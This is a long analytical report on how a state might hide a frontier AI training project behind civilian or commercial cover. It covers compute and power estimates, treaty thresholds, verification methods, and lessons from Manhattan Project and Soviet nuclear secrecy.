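# Concealing frontier AI projects behind civilian or commercial cover

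## What a hidden AI project is and why a state might want one

A hidden AI project is a state's attempt to build one of the world's most capable AI models without its rivals finding out. The state may hide the whole project, or it may leave the buildings in plain view and pass them off as a cloud business, a commercial laboratory or a scientific computing center. Governments have run large secret programs before, including nuclear and biological weapons programs, and rivals uncovered some early and others very late. AI adds a further difficulty because companies all over the world buy the same equipment to run chatbots and search engines. Outside analysts can therefore conclude very little from the equipment alone about whether a state is hiding a project.

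### The parts of a frontier project

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, uses "frontier" for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, so the models it covers change over time.

To build such a model, a state needs chips, a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them, researchers, and money, and it must then carry out a training run. During training, the chips process enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the billions of numbers that make up the model. This can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. The same chips in the same building can do both, so outsiders have trouble checking a claim that a data center only runs inference for customers.

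Analysts measure AI training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, such as multiplications, that it takes. (FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.) In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. This figure dates quickly because the computing needed for frontier training has doubled about every six months for a decade, according to an estimate by the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

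Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the number precision common in training. At that speed, 10²⁵ FLOP would take one chip more than three hundred years and ten thousand chips about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips in a large cluster (a group of chips linked to work on one job) spend much of their time waiting for data. The unit is also crude because it usually reflects only arithmetic speed, while memory and the links between chips also matter a good deal for training a large model.

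People who think about verification focus on chips more than on any of the other parts. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm at almost no cost, but somebody has to make, ship and plug in every chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that few companies can supply or use chips on this scale, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

### Hiding that a project exists, and hiding what it is for

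Concealing existence means keeping rivals from learning that a facility or program is there. For example, a defense ministry might fill a hall on a military base with AI chips and leave the hall out of every budget, register and press release. Rivals who have never heard of the hall would not know to ask what it does.

A state conceals a facility's purpose by letting rivals see the facility while giving them a false account of it. For example, a state-owned cloud company might publicly open a data center and say that it rents computing to hospitals and online shops, but devote most of the chips to a military model. Renting to hospitals and shops is the cover, meaning the civilian or commercial activity, real or invented, that the state uses to explain what outsiders can see.

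Ordinary commercial secrecy is different from hiding a project, though the two can look similar for a while. A laboratory may announce a model and name the campus where it trained it, yet keep the training data and methods secret. Its competitors know that the project exists and what it is for, but not how the model was made. In the months before the announcement, however, the company is as silent to outsiders as a secret state program. Companies also practice compartmentalization, which means giving workers only the information their own tasks require, so finding it inside an organization is weak evidence of anything sinister.

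Wasil and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between two things that inspectors under a future treaty would have to detect: unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs, which may take place inside a known data center. The distinction matters because the evidence differs. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check one another's promises on AI, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that a state can see the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power without any cooperation, but has no reliable detailed knowledge of the computations themselves. If they are right, an analyst should expect to be better at finding a large cluster than at determining what its owner uses it for.

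### Reasons to hide

A state might hide an AI project because it fears attack. A government that believed a rival was close to a decisive military advantage might try to stop the rival's project by hacking, sabotage or bombing. A deterrence proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction rests on this expectation. Secrecy would protect the project from bombing because an attacker would need to know its location.

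Export controls are a more everyday motive for concealment, and they were a current issue in late 2026. The United States restricts which AI chips China may buy. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under license. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued further rules on remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. A government whose laboratories use forbidden chips, obtained through smuggling for instance, has reason to hide the chips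 even if it is willing to publicize the model. The motive weakens as a country switches to its own chips. Bessent noted that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s while China built up its own chip industry, which he judged to be many years behind.

A third motive would be to cheat on an international agreement to cap training runs, though no such agreement exists yet. Each state would be safer if the others complied, but it would gain an advantage by cheating, and that advantage would be largest if everyone else complied. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but fail to because neither can trust the other. The temptation to hide may start before an agreement is signed, since a state that expects a cap might not want rivals to learn how much computing power it already has.

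A government may also hide a project to avoid alarm abroad or at home. It may fear that disclosure would push rivals to speed up, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that frontier AI could become a source of tension and an arms race. In the United States, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that midterm voters of both parties showed their opposition to unfettered data center growth. That opposition is about noise and the environment, not military secrets, but it shows that even civilian computing can cause political trouble that an official might want to avoid.

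### Reasons to be seen

Secrecy makes a project slower and more expensive. A hidden project cannot order from the biggest suppliers, hire the usual contractors or ask the local utility for a connection in its own name. The resulting delays matter in a field where models are outdated within a year, though their length is uncertain. Secrecy also makes recruiting harder, because the researchers a project most needs can usually work elsewhere, and many of them want to publish, talk to colleagues and be credited on a famous model. A commercial developer pays for its chips partly by selling access to its models, and it learns from how customers use them. A hidden cluster has neither the revenue nor the feedback. Giving a false account of a visible facility loses less money, since the cover business can be real and profitable.

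A capability also cannot deter rivals who do not know about it, so a state that wants to deter attacks may prefer to reveal its model and hide only the details. A government caught with one secret cluster will struggle to convince rivals that it has no others.

These considerations make full concealment an odd choice for a state that can buy the chips it wants, feels safe from attack and has a thriving AI industry. A state that is under export controls or expects a strike is a more likely candidate. An analyst can use motive only to decide where to look first, because many states have a motive but no hidden project.

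### What states have promised each other

No treaty publicly known to be in force in early December 2026 limits the training of AI models or requires states to declare their clusters. The closest to a general AI treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, reported that the convention needs five ratifications to take effect and that only the European Union had deposited one by September 2026. The convention aims to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it would not limit training runs even if it took effect.

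The United States and China agreed at a Washington summit in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which agree closely, though the American one says "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions declarations or limits on computing. Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

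In a November speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, pointed out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The channel would give neither government a reason to disclose a secret training run that goes to plan, because it covers only incidents.

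Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne). The Chinese foreign ministry spoke of preventing safety risks and keeping AI under human control but named no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, but KJZZ reported that no content or timetable was available. Even a precise rule on human involvement would govern only the use of AI in war, so a state could follow it while secretly training any AI system it wanted.

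OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies have committed to the White House to engage an outside auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards of internal control by the end of January 2027, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. The companies made these commitments to their own government, and the commitments don't give China or anyone else a right to know where the chips are.

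### What "undeclared" means without a duty to declare

An undeclared cluster is a large group of AI chips that its owner has not disclosed to rivals or, where an agreement exists, to inspectors. In nuclear matters, "undeclared" implies wrongdoing, because leaving out a facility may itself be a breach. States under international safeguards tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what nuclear material and facilities they have, and the agency checks those statements, partly against satellite images.

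AI has no such list of declared facilities. As of December 2026, an undeclared cluster is simply one its owner has not disclosed, and the owner may be a bank, a chip company testing its products or an intelligence service doing its ordinary work. Governments also have a defensible reason for secrecy, because a cluster's location or capacity alone can reveal other strategic secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. The analyst therefore has to assemble a list from company announcements, chip sales and power connections, and a cluster's absence from it may only show that the list is incomplete. Suspicion then has to rest mostly on a cluster's size and use. A false official statement also deserves weight. A government that describes a military AI training site as a weather center breaks no AI treaty, but it has lied, and an analyst can ask why.

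"Hidden" would have a more definite meaning if states adopted something like the reporting system that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes as under discussion. Developers would notify their government or an international body before a very large training run, and the company supplying the computing power would check that notice before granting access. An unreported run would then be a violation. The check would be much weaker in a country where the same government owns the supplier and runs the project.

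### What an analyst can collect

Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to check on AI development and sort them by whose consent they need. Five require an agreement because they depend on access or special hardware: inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, chips that report their location, and chips that report forbidden use.

The remaining five work without one. Wasil and colleagues group them as national technical means, an arms control term for satellites, signals interception and other intelligence collection that a state can carry out without the target's consent. Satellites can pick up a facility's signature, an observable trace such as heat, power draw or cooling equipment that sets it apart from ordinary buildings. Insiders can report what they know, and are probably the best hope for learning a building's purpose. Electricity data can suggest how much computing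 a site does, although Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Customs records can show more chips entering a region than its known data centers need, and financial intelligence can show who paid for them. The customs figures are also used in chip accounting, which compares the number of chips made with the number whose owner and location are known.

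Private groups can do some of this too. Wasil and colleagues cite the Open Nuclear Network, which used commercial satellite images to show new tunneling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Analysts can also use public information such as research papers, job advertisements and company filings.

Later sections assess past searches by their time to detection, which is the number of years between the start of a secret program and a rival's confident identification of it, and by their false alarms, which are suspected programs that turned out not to exist. An analyst who raises the alarm on thinner evidence will find real projects sooner but will also wrongly accuse more civilian sites, such as weather centers.

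## How large the hidden project has to be

An analyst looking for a hidden project needs a rough idea of its size. Four numbers multiplied together give the computing done in a training run:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

No training run gets near its chips' peak computing speed, because the chips spend so much time waiting for data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that ordinary training achieves 15% to 35% of peak. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, assume 40%.

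An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so 10,000 of them running at 35% of peak deliver 3.5×10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 3×10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days. Over the same period, 100,000 chips deliver about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, and 500,000 deliver about 1.5×10²⁷.

Each of these totals could be off by a factor of two. They fall by more than half if the chips run at 15% of their peak speed. They roughly double if the project trains with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because an H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. Berg and Ho assume the 8-bit rate, but only one model in Denain and Wu's sample, MiniMax-M2, was trained that way.

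### Known models and proposed limits

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and that Meta used 3.8×10²⁵ to train Llama 3.1-405B. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could train a model of that class in a little over three months. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. At 35% of peak performance, 500,000 H100-equivalents could match that run in about a month and 100,000 in five and a half months, but 10,000 would need four and a half years.

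Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. Epoch AI rates its figure for Llama as high-precision because it knows the model's size and the amount of training data, but it calls its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5×10²⁶, speculative. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI may estimate the amount of computing from the model's test scores. In its tests on models with known totals, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

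The frontier of late 2026 may also be well above Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and a year of growth at that rate from Grok 4 would give a run of 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP. Either growth has slowed or developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate their largest runs.

Proposals for international agreements on AI differ by up to a factor of a thousand on how much compute a training run may use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) cites 10²⁵ as a possible initial ceiling. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) gives an example with a limit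 of 10²⁷ and registration above 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and colleagues chose the same two numbers as Aguirre, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of eight proposals. The other four proposals in the survey set no threshold.

Scher and colleagues set their limit low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. Their limit is below the compute used to train models already in wide use, such as DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP.

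The threshold largely determines how many chips a violation requires. Running at 35% of peak performance for 100 days, one H100 performs about 3×10²¹ FLOP. A state could break a 10²⁴ FLOP limit with about 330 chips, but it would need 3,300 to pass 10²⁵ and 330,000 to pass 10²⁷. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-meter container, so four containers could hold enough chips to break the 10²⁴ limit.

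A violator can also use fewer chips for longer, which is a reason to limit the size of clusters as well as training runs. Scher and colleagues would forbid more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At that limit, reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than five years. Aguirre would require extra verification for linked clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s.

### From chips to megawatts

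Berg and Ho put the power draw of a server with eight H100s at 10,200 watts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips need 13 megawatts, 100,000 need 130 and 500,000 need 650. These figures cover only IT power, the electricity used by the computers. Berg and Ho allow another 10% for cooling and electrical losses. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to start missing data centers below 10 megawatts, and the smallest of these clusters is close to that size.

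Newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a profile of a Google data center in Nebraska, estimates that the site had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts of IT power in mid-2026, or 1.2 kilowatts each. For the third quarter of 2028 it projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each. The difference between individual buildings is larger. Epoch AI assigns 79 megawatts to each building, but the first, which opened in 2024, held about 40,000 H100-equivalents, and the fifth would hold about 400,000.

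The 2028 figures are a projection. In May 2026 Google had not started building the fourth and fifth buildings, and Epoch AI inferred them from cleared land. A state under export controls also might not get such efficient chips. With older or smuggled hardware, it would still need about 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or more. Still, an analyst who knows only that a site draws 130 megawatts should allow for anything from 100,000 to about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The upper figure assumes Omaha's projected average efficiency.

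The chips don't all have to be in one building. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, could let groups of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Each site would then draw only 6 or 7 megawatts, but splitting the chips up does not reduce the number the project has to buy.

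### Why one run understates the need

The formula covers only the final run, which produces the finished model. Before it, developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that fail or are never released. Denain and Wu estimated the scale of this earlier work from the stock market filings of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and from their own previous work on OpenAI. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and excluding that model's family lowers it to about 12%.

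These are shares of spending. The shares of operations may differ, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, but chip-time matters more for sizing a cluster, and spending is a fair guide to chip-time. If a hidden project had 100,000 chips and divided their time as OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, its final run would get about 35 days a year and reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of what the formula gives for 100 days. A project that copies proven methods could spend less on experiments, but Z.ai, which was also behind the leaders, spent about the same share on them as OpenAI.

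Reinforcement learning adds to the chip-time a project needs. In this stage, the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Most of the work is inference, which leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 5% to 20% of peak in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. At 10%, 100,000 chips would do under 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A threshold based only on FLOP would therefore miss much of the chip-time needed to train a modern model.

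AI agents that write code and run experiments also need chips, because each copy runs inference. A secret project that can't recruit enough researchers would have a particular reason to use agents, and the more it used, the more chips it would need beyond those for training.

A whole research program needs far more computing than a single training run, as the leading companies' total holdings show. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.19 million and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five companies it covers, 615,000. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and inference in 2025. A hidden project with no customers could skip most of that inference, but even 500,000 chips devoted entirely to research would fall well short of what OpenAI used for research.

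### What reduces the need

Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, lowers the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use a historical average of threefold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 33,000 a year from now and 11,000 a year later. At the 60-fold rate, it would take about 1,700 after one year and fewer than 30 after two, which is hard to believe as a lasting trend. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

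A hidden project would not get these savings automatically. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computing power to develop and test new methods, sometimes a lot of it. A small secret team would probably depend on methods that others publish or that its own government steals. An essay from Epoch AI argues that borrowed ideas are unlikely to make up for a tenfold gap in computing power. The borrower has to work out which ideas matter and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run while the leaders keep advancing.

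Starting from an existing model saves much more computation. Anyone can download Llama 3.1-405B, which took nearly 4×10²⁵ FLOP to train. A state could then train it further on its own data and tasks. Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for such additional training. About 33 H100s could perform that much computation in 100 days at 35% of peak performance, or about 115 at the 10% that is more typical of reinforcement learning. A project can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

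Theft could shrink a hidden project the most. A state that stole a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, could skip the original training run and would need chips only to use and adapt the model. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights against theft among the measures that governments would have to start on early. An analyst who sees no sign of a large cluster can conclude that the state probably did not train a powerful model from scratch, but not that it lacks one.

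The size of the cluster a state has to hide depends on what it wants. If it wants one particular ability, such as help with cyberattacks at the level of today's best models, the cluster it needs gets smaller every year as methods improve. If it wants to keep up with the leading companies, it needs a bigger cluster every year, because those companies also benefit from better methods and their training runs have been growing about fivefold a year.

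### Three project sizes

The cost per chip depends on which expenses are included. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. Berg and Ho's figure for computing speed per dollar implies about $45,000 per H100. The mid-2026 estimate for Omaha, $9.0 billion for 199,000 H100-equivalents, also comes to about $45,000 each. Epoch AI expects Omaha's average cost per H100-equivalent to fall to about $17,000 by 2028. A project that buys through smugglers probably pays more than the market price.

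Hiding a run inside a real cloud business may cost a state far less than building a cluster for it. Denain and Wu assume rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At those prices, diverting 100,000 chips from paying customers for 100 days would lose $360 million to $720 million in rent, while building the cluster would cost about $4.5 billion.

Half a million H100-equivalents is a reasonable upper size for a hidden project. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. A single project of 500,000 would have needed most of that median. Legal supply is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Berg and Ho describe a hypothetical American national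 project that would pool the country's private AI chips and have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

The FLOP column is based on an assumed final training run of 100 days on all the chips at 35% of peak performance, and the costs are based on an assumed price of $45,000 per H100-equivalent.

| Project | H100-equivalents | IT power with H100s | IT power at Omaha's projected 2028 average | Rough cost | FLOP reached |
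|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,000 | 13 MW | 4 MW | $0.45 billion | 3×10²⁵ |
| Medium | 100,000 | 130 MW | 44 MW | $4.5 billion | 3×10²⁶ |
| Large | 500,000 | 650 MW | 220 MW | $23 billion | 1.5×10²⁷ |

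## How the Manhattan Project and the Soviet closed cities kept secrets

The Manhattan Project was comparable in cost and electricity use to a hidden AI project with several hundred thousand chips. It cost about $2 billion, or around $30 billion in 2012 prices, according to Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, drew an average of 269 megawatts in August 1945, enough to run about 200,000 H100s. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, found from national statistics that Oak Ridge used 0.9% of the country's electricity. Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer for the project, later wrote that the share was one-seventh, but Reed suspects he had in mind the site's share of the regional utility's capacity.

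The Manhattan Project needed far more people than a computing cluster would. Wellerstein gives a peak of 125,310 workers in June 1944, less than two years after serious work began. He estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, though his count of hires may include some people twice. The total far exceeds the peak because workers kept leaving. At the Hanford plutonium site in Washington state, a fifth of the construction workforce turned over every month. Wellerstein has seen estimates of about 600,000 people for the Soviet bomb.

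The two programs only partly support the common view that a project of this size cannot stay secret. Each government hid some things well and others badly, and much depended on who was looking.

### Dividing up what people knew

The Army took over the atomic program in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. He called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The rules quoted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* required supervisors to organize workers into small teams that could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. Badges showed guards which areas a worker could enter.

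The Army applied the same principle to documents and purchasing. It broke up plant blueprints so that no one person saw much of the whole, and required suppliers to make and assemble equipment in different places. Plant managers split orders for raw materials among several firms. Officials also used code names. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was called Site Y, plutonium was called 94, and the physicist Arthur Compton was called A. H. Comas.

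Most people at Oak Ridge did not know what they were making. Restricted Data, Wellerstein's blog, quotes several of them from a 1947 radio program. One woman held freshly washed uniforms up to an instrument and sent back any that made it click. She learned only after the war that she had been checking them for radiation. A man spent three years turning a valve whenever a dial reached 100. Another threatened to quit because no smoke ever came out of what he thought were smokestacks, which were air intakes. At the electromagnetic plant, where operators adjusted the machines that separated uranium, managers gave staff a plausible but false account of the process and the product. When Gladys Owens, one of those operators, came back in 2004, she asked the plant's historian, Ray Smith, to show her what she had been doing.

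This ignorance made the turnover tolerable, since most who left had little to tell. It also meant that security officers could not explain to workers why silence mattered, so they had to appeal to patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front.

Groves also kept the project secret from most of Congress. The Army paid for the early work out of its ordinary engineering budget, but by 1944 it expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year. Congress was unlikely to approve that much without some explanation, so Secretary of War Henry Stimson and a few colleagues briefed seven leaders of the House and Senate, who got the money approved without telling the other members.

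### What the public could have pieced together

Army investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage, according to the project's official history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks were careless talk, and some were hardly leaks. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

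In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every American editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium. Groves had at first feared, reasonably, that the request would do more harm than good, since it told every newsroom which subjects the government cared about. Army censors eventually read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, but they let papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford print some local news. The Army had forced many people off their land at Hanford, and the Office of Censorship argued that total silence would attract more attention than a few controlled stories.

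The press still revealed a good deal. *Business Week* ran an article in 1943 about the laundry at Oak Ridge and called the place "probably the Army's most secret project". Late that year a *Washington Post* columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. Tennessee newspapers quoted a general on secret production of a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship had both later stories withdrawn, but only after some papers had printed them.

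People with a little more access guessed the purpose too. Representative Albert Engel complained to Stimson in February 1945 that he had heard the project involved "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product would destroy Berlin (Wellerstein, *Documents from Restricted Data*). That winter, seven Indian scientists on an official visit to the United States asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. Security officers looked for a leak, but the visitors said they had worked it out themselves.

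The Army hid the project's purpose from most of the public until President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, but it did not really hide from Americans that a very large secret project existed. The cases of Engel and the Indian scientists suggest that the secret was already poorly kept from people who had both a reason to ask and some relevant knowledge.

### What Germany and Japan missed and the Soviet Union learned

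The Army most wanted to keep the project secret from Germany and Japan, and as far as anyone has found, it succeeded. Its counterintelligence officers uncovered no Axis espionage against the project. This would be weak evidence by itself, because they also thought they had defeated Soviet espionage. According to the project's internal history, written in 1944, prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out (Aftergood, 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). Trials, confessions and decoded cables later exposed the Soviet sources, but nothing comparable has come to light about Germany or Japan.

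The Soviet Union was an ally with a large diplomatic staff in the United States and sympathizers among American scientists. In October 1942, a few months after the Army took over, a leading Communist on the West Coast advised a party member at the Berkeley radiation laboratory to keep his job to learn about the secret work there. American agents discovered by February 1943 that information from the laboratory was reaching the Soviet consulate in San Francisco. They broke up that group, cut off another source at Berkeley the next year, and stopped a third effort at the Chicago laboratory in 1944. In the Chicago case, the Soviet agent had already passed on considerable technical information.

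Counterintelligence did not identify the most important spies until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviets technical details of the bomb in June 1945 and kept passing them information until the British arrested him in early 1950. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at the laboratory, passed on data through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. The spying of Theodore Hall, a very young American physicist at Los Alamos, did not become public until the US government released decoded Soviet cables in the mid-1990s. Espionage saved the Soviets a year or two in building their own bomb, according to Burr (2009), a historian of nuclear weapons policy.

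Groves knowingly took security risks with staff. In 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer concluded that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, might still have Communist ties and suggested replacing him. Within weeks, Groves had Oppenheimer cleared as "absolutely essential to the project". Groves thought he was loyal, but a secret project that needs scarce experts will often have to employ people its security officers distrust.

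### The missing fission papers

Missing papers also gave Soviet physicists a clue that didn't depend on spies. In 1940 a committee of the US National Research Council persuaded most American scientists to withhold papers on uranium fission, the reaction that powers an atomic bomb. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a Red Army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and that their governments had classified the work. He wrote to Stalin urging him to resume Soviet research and build a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

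The inference depended on knowing what the journals had looked like before. Soviet physicists had followed foreign work closely. In February 1941 another of them had urged the defense commissar to develop atomic energy for war, relying on research mostly published abroad (Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Flyorov had co-discovered spontaneous fission, so he knew the field well enough to see that the lack of papers was odd. Wars take physicists away from their own research, so a fall in papers across all of physics would have been weak evidence, but the gap he spotted was in one subject with obvious military uses.

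Even so, missing papers could not show where the Americans were working or how far they had got. The Soviet government brought Flyorov back from the front in 1943, after its intelligence service had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project. His reasoning justified looking further, and an analyst who noticed today that AI researchers had stopped publishing would have about as good a reason to do the same.

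### The Soviet closed cities

Oak Ridge was a town of 75,000 people that appeared on no official map, and its gates did not open to the public until March 1949. The Soviet Union built a lasting system of closed towns. Soviet physicists designed weapons at Arzamas-16, in the town of Sarov east of Moscow, while workers produced plutonium at Chelyabinsk-40 in the southern Urals and enriched uranium at Sverdlovsk-44, also in the Urals. Each place was named after a larger open city some distance away, with a postal number added, and mapmakers left them all off public maps. Residents needed passes to enter or leave and could not tell outsiders where they lived or worked. In return, the state stocked their shops with food and goods that were hard to get elsewhere.

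The Soviet government had more control over its nuclear program than Groves had over the Manhattan Project. The Ministry for Internal Affairs, which also ran the secret police and the prison camps, managed the nuclear facilities directly. The country had no free press to censor and no legislators who could demand to see the sites. According to Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), CIA field officers were reporting by March 1948 that no useful scientific information was coming out of the Soviet Union.

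American analysts nevertheless knew the program existed, and from 1946 they regularly forecast when it would succeed. The closed cities hid where the work was and how fast it was going. For example, they hid the reactor near Chelyabinsk, described in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb. Aerial photographs might have helped, but the American U-2 spy plane did not fly over the Soviet Union until 1956.

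### German scientists and pure calcium

The best early information came from Germans. The Soviets had taken some German nuclear specialists east in 1945, and at first they guarded them loosely. In 1946 the physicist Adolf Krebs visited Elektrostal, 40 miles east of Moscow, for a job interview with Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the Third Reich. Krebs learned enough to report that Riehl's team was processing uranium on a production scale. The Soviets let him return to East Germany, and he crossed to the West at once. Four more physicists did much the same before the Soviets tightened security.

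After that, Western intelligence read the letters the scientists sent home. Censors had removed most of the substance, but several members of Riehl's team gave the same Moscow post office box as their address, and one of Riehl's own letters had an Elektrostal postmark. Western intelligence could tell from the letters who was working together and roughly where, but not how close the Soviets were to a bomb.

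In December 1946, a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant had begun making distilled calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was sending 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Very pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody had a non-nuclear use for that much. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of calcium leaving for Elektrostal, and wartime aerial photographs of the Bitterfeld plant matched the production figures. Analysts calculated that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

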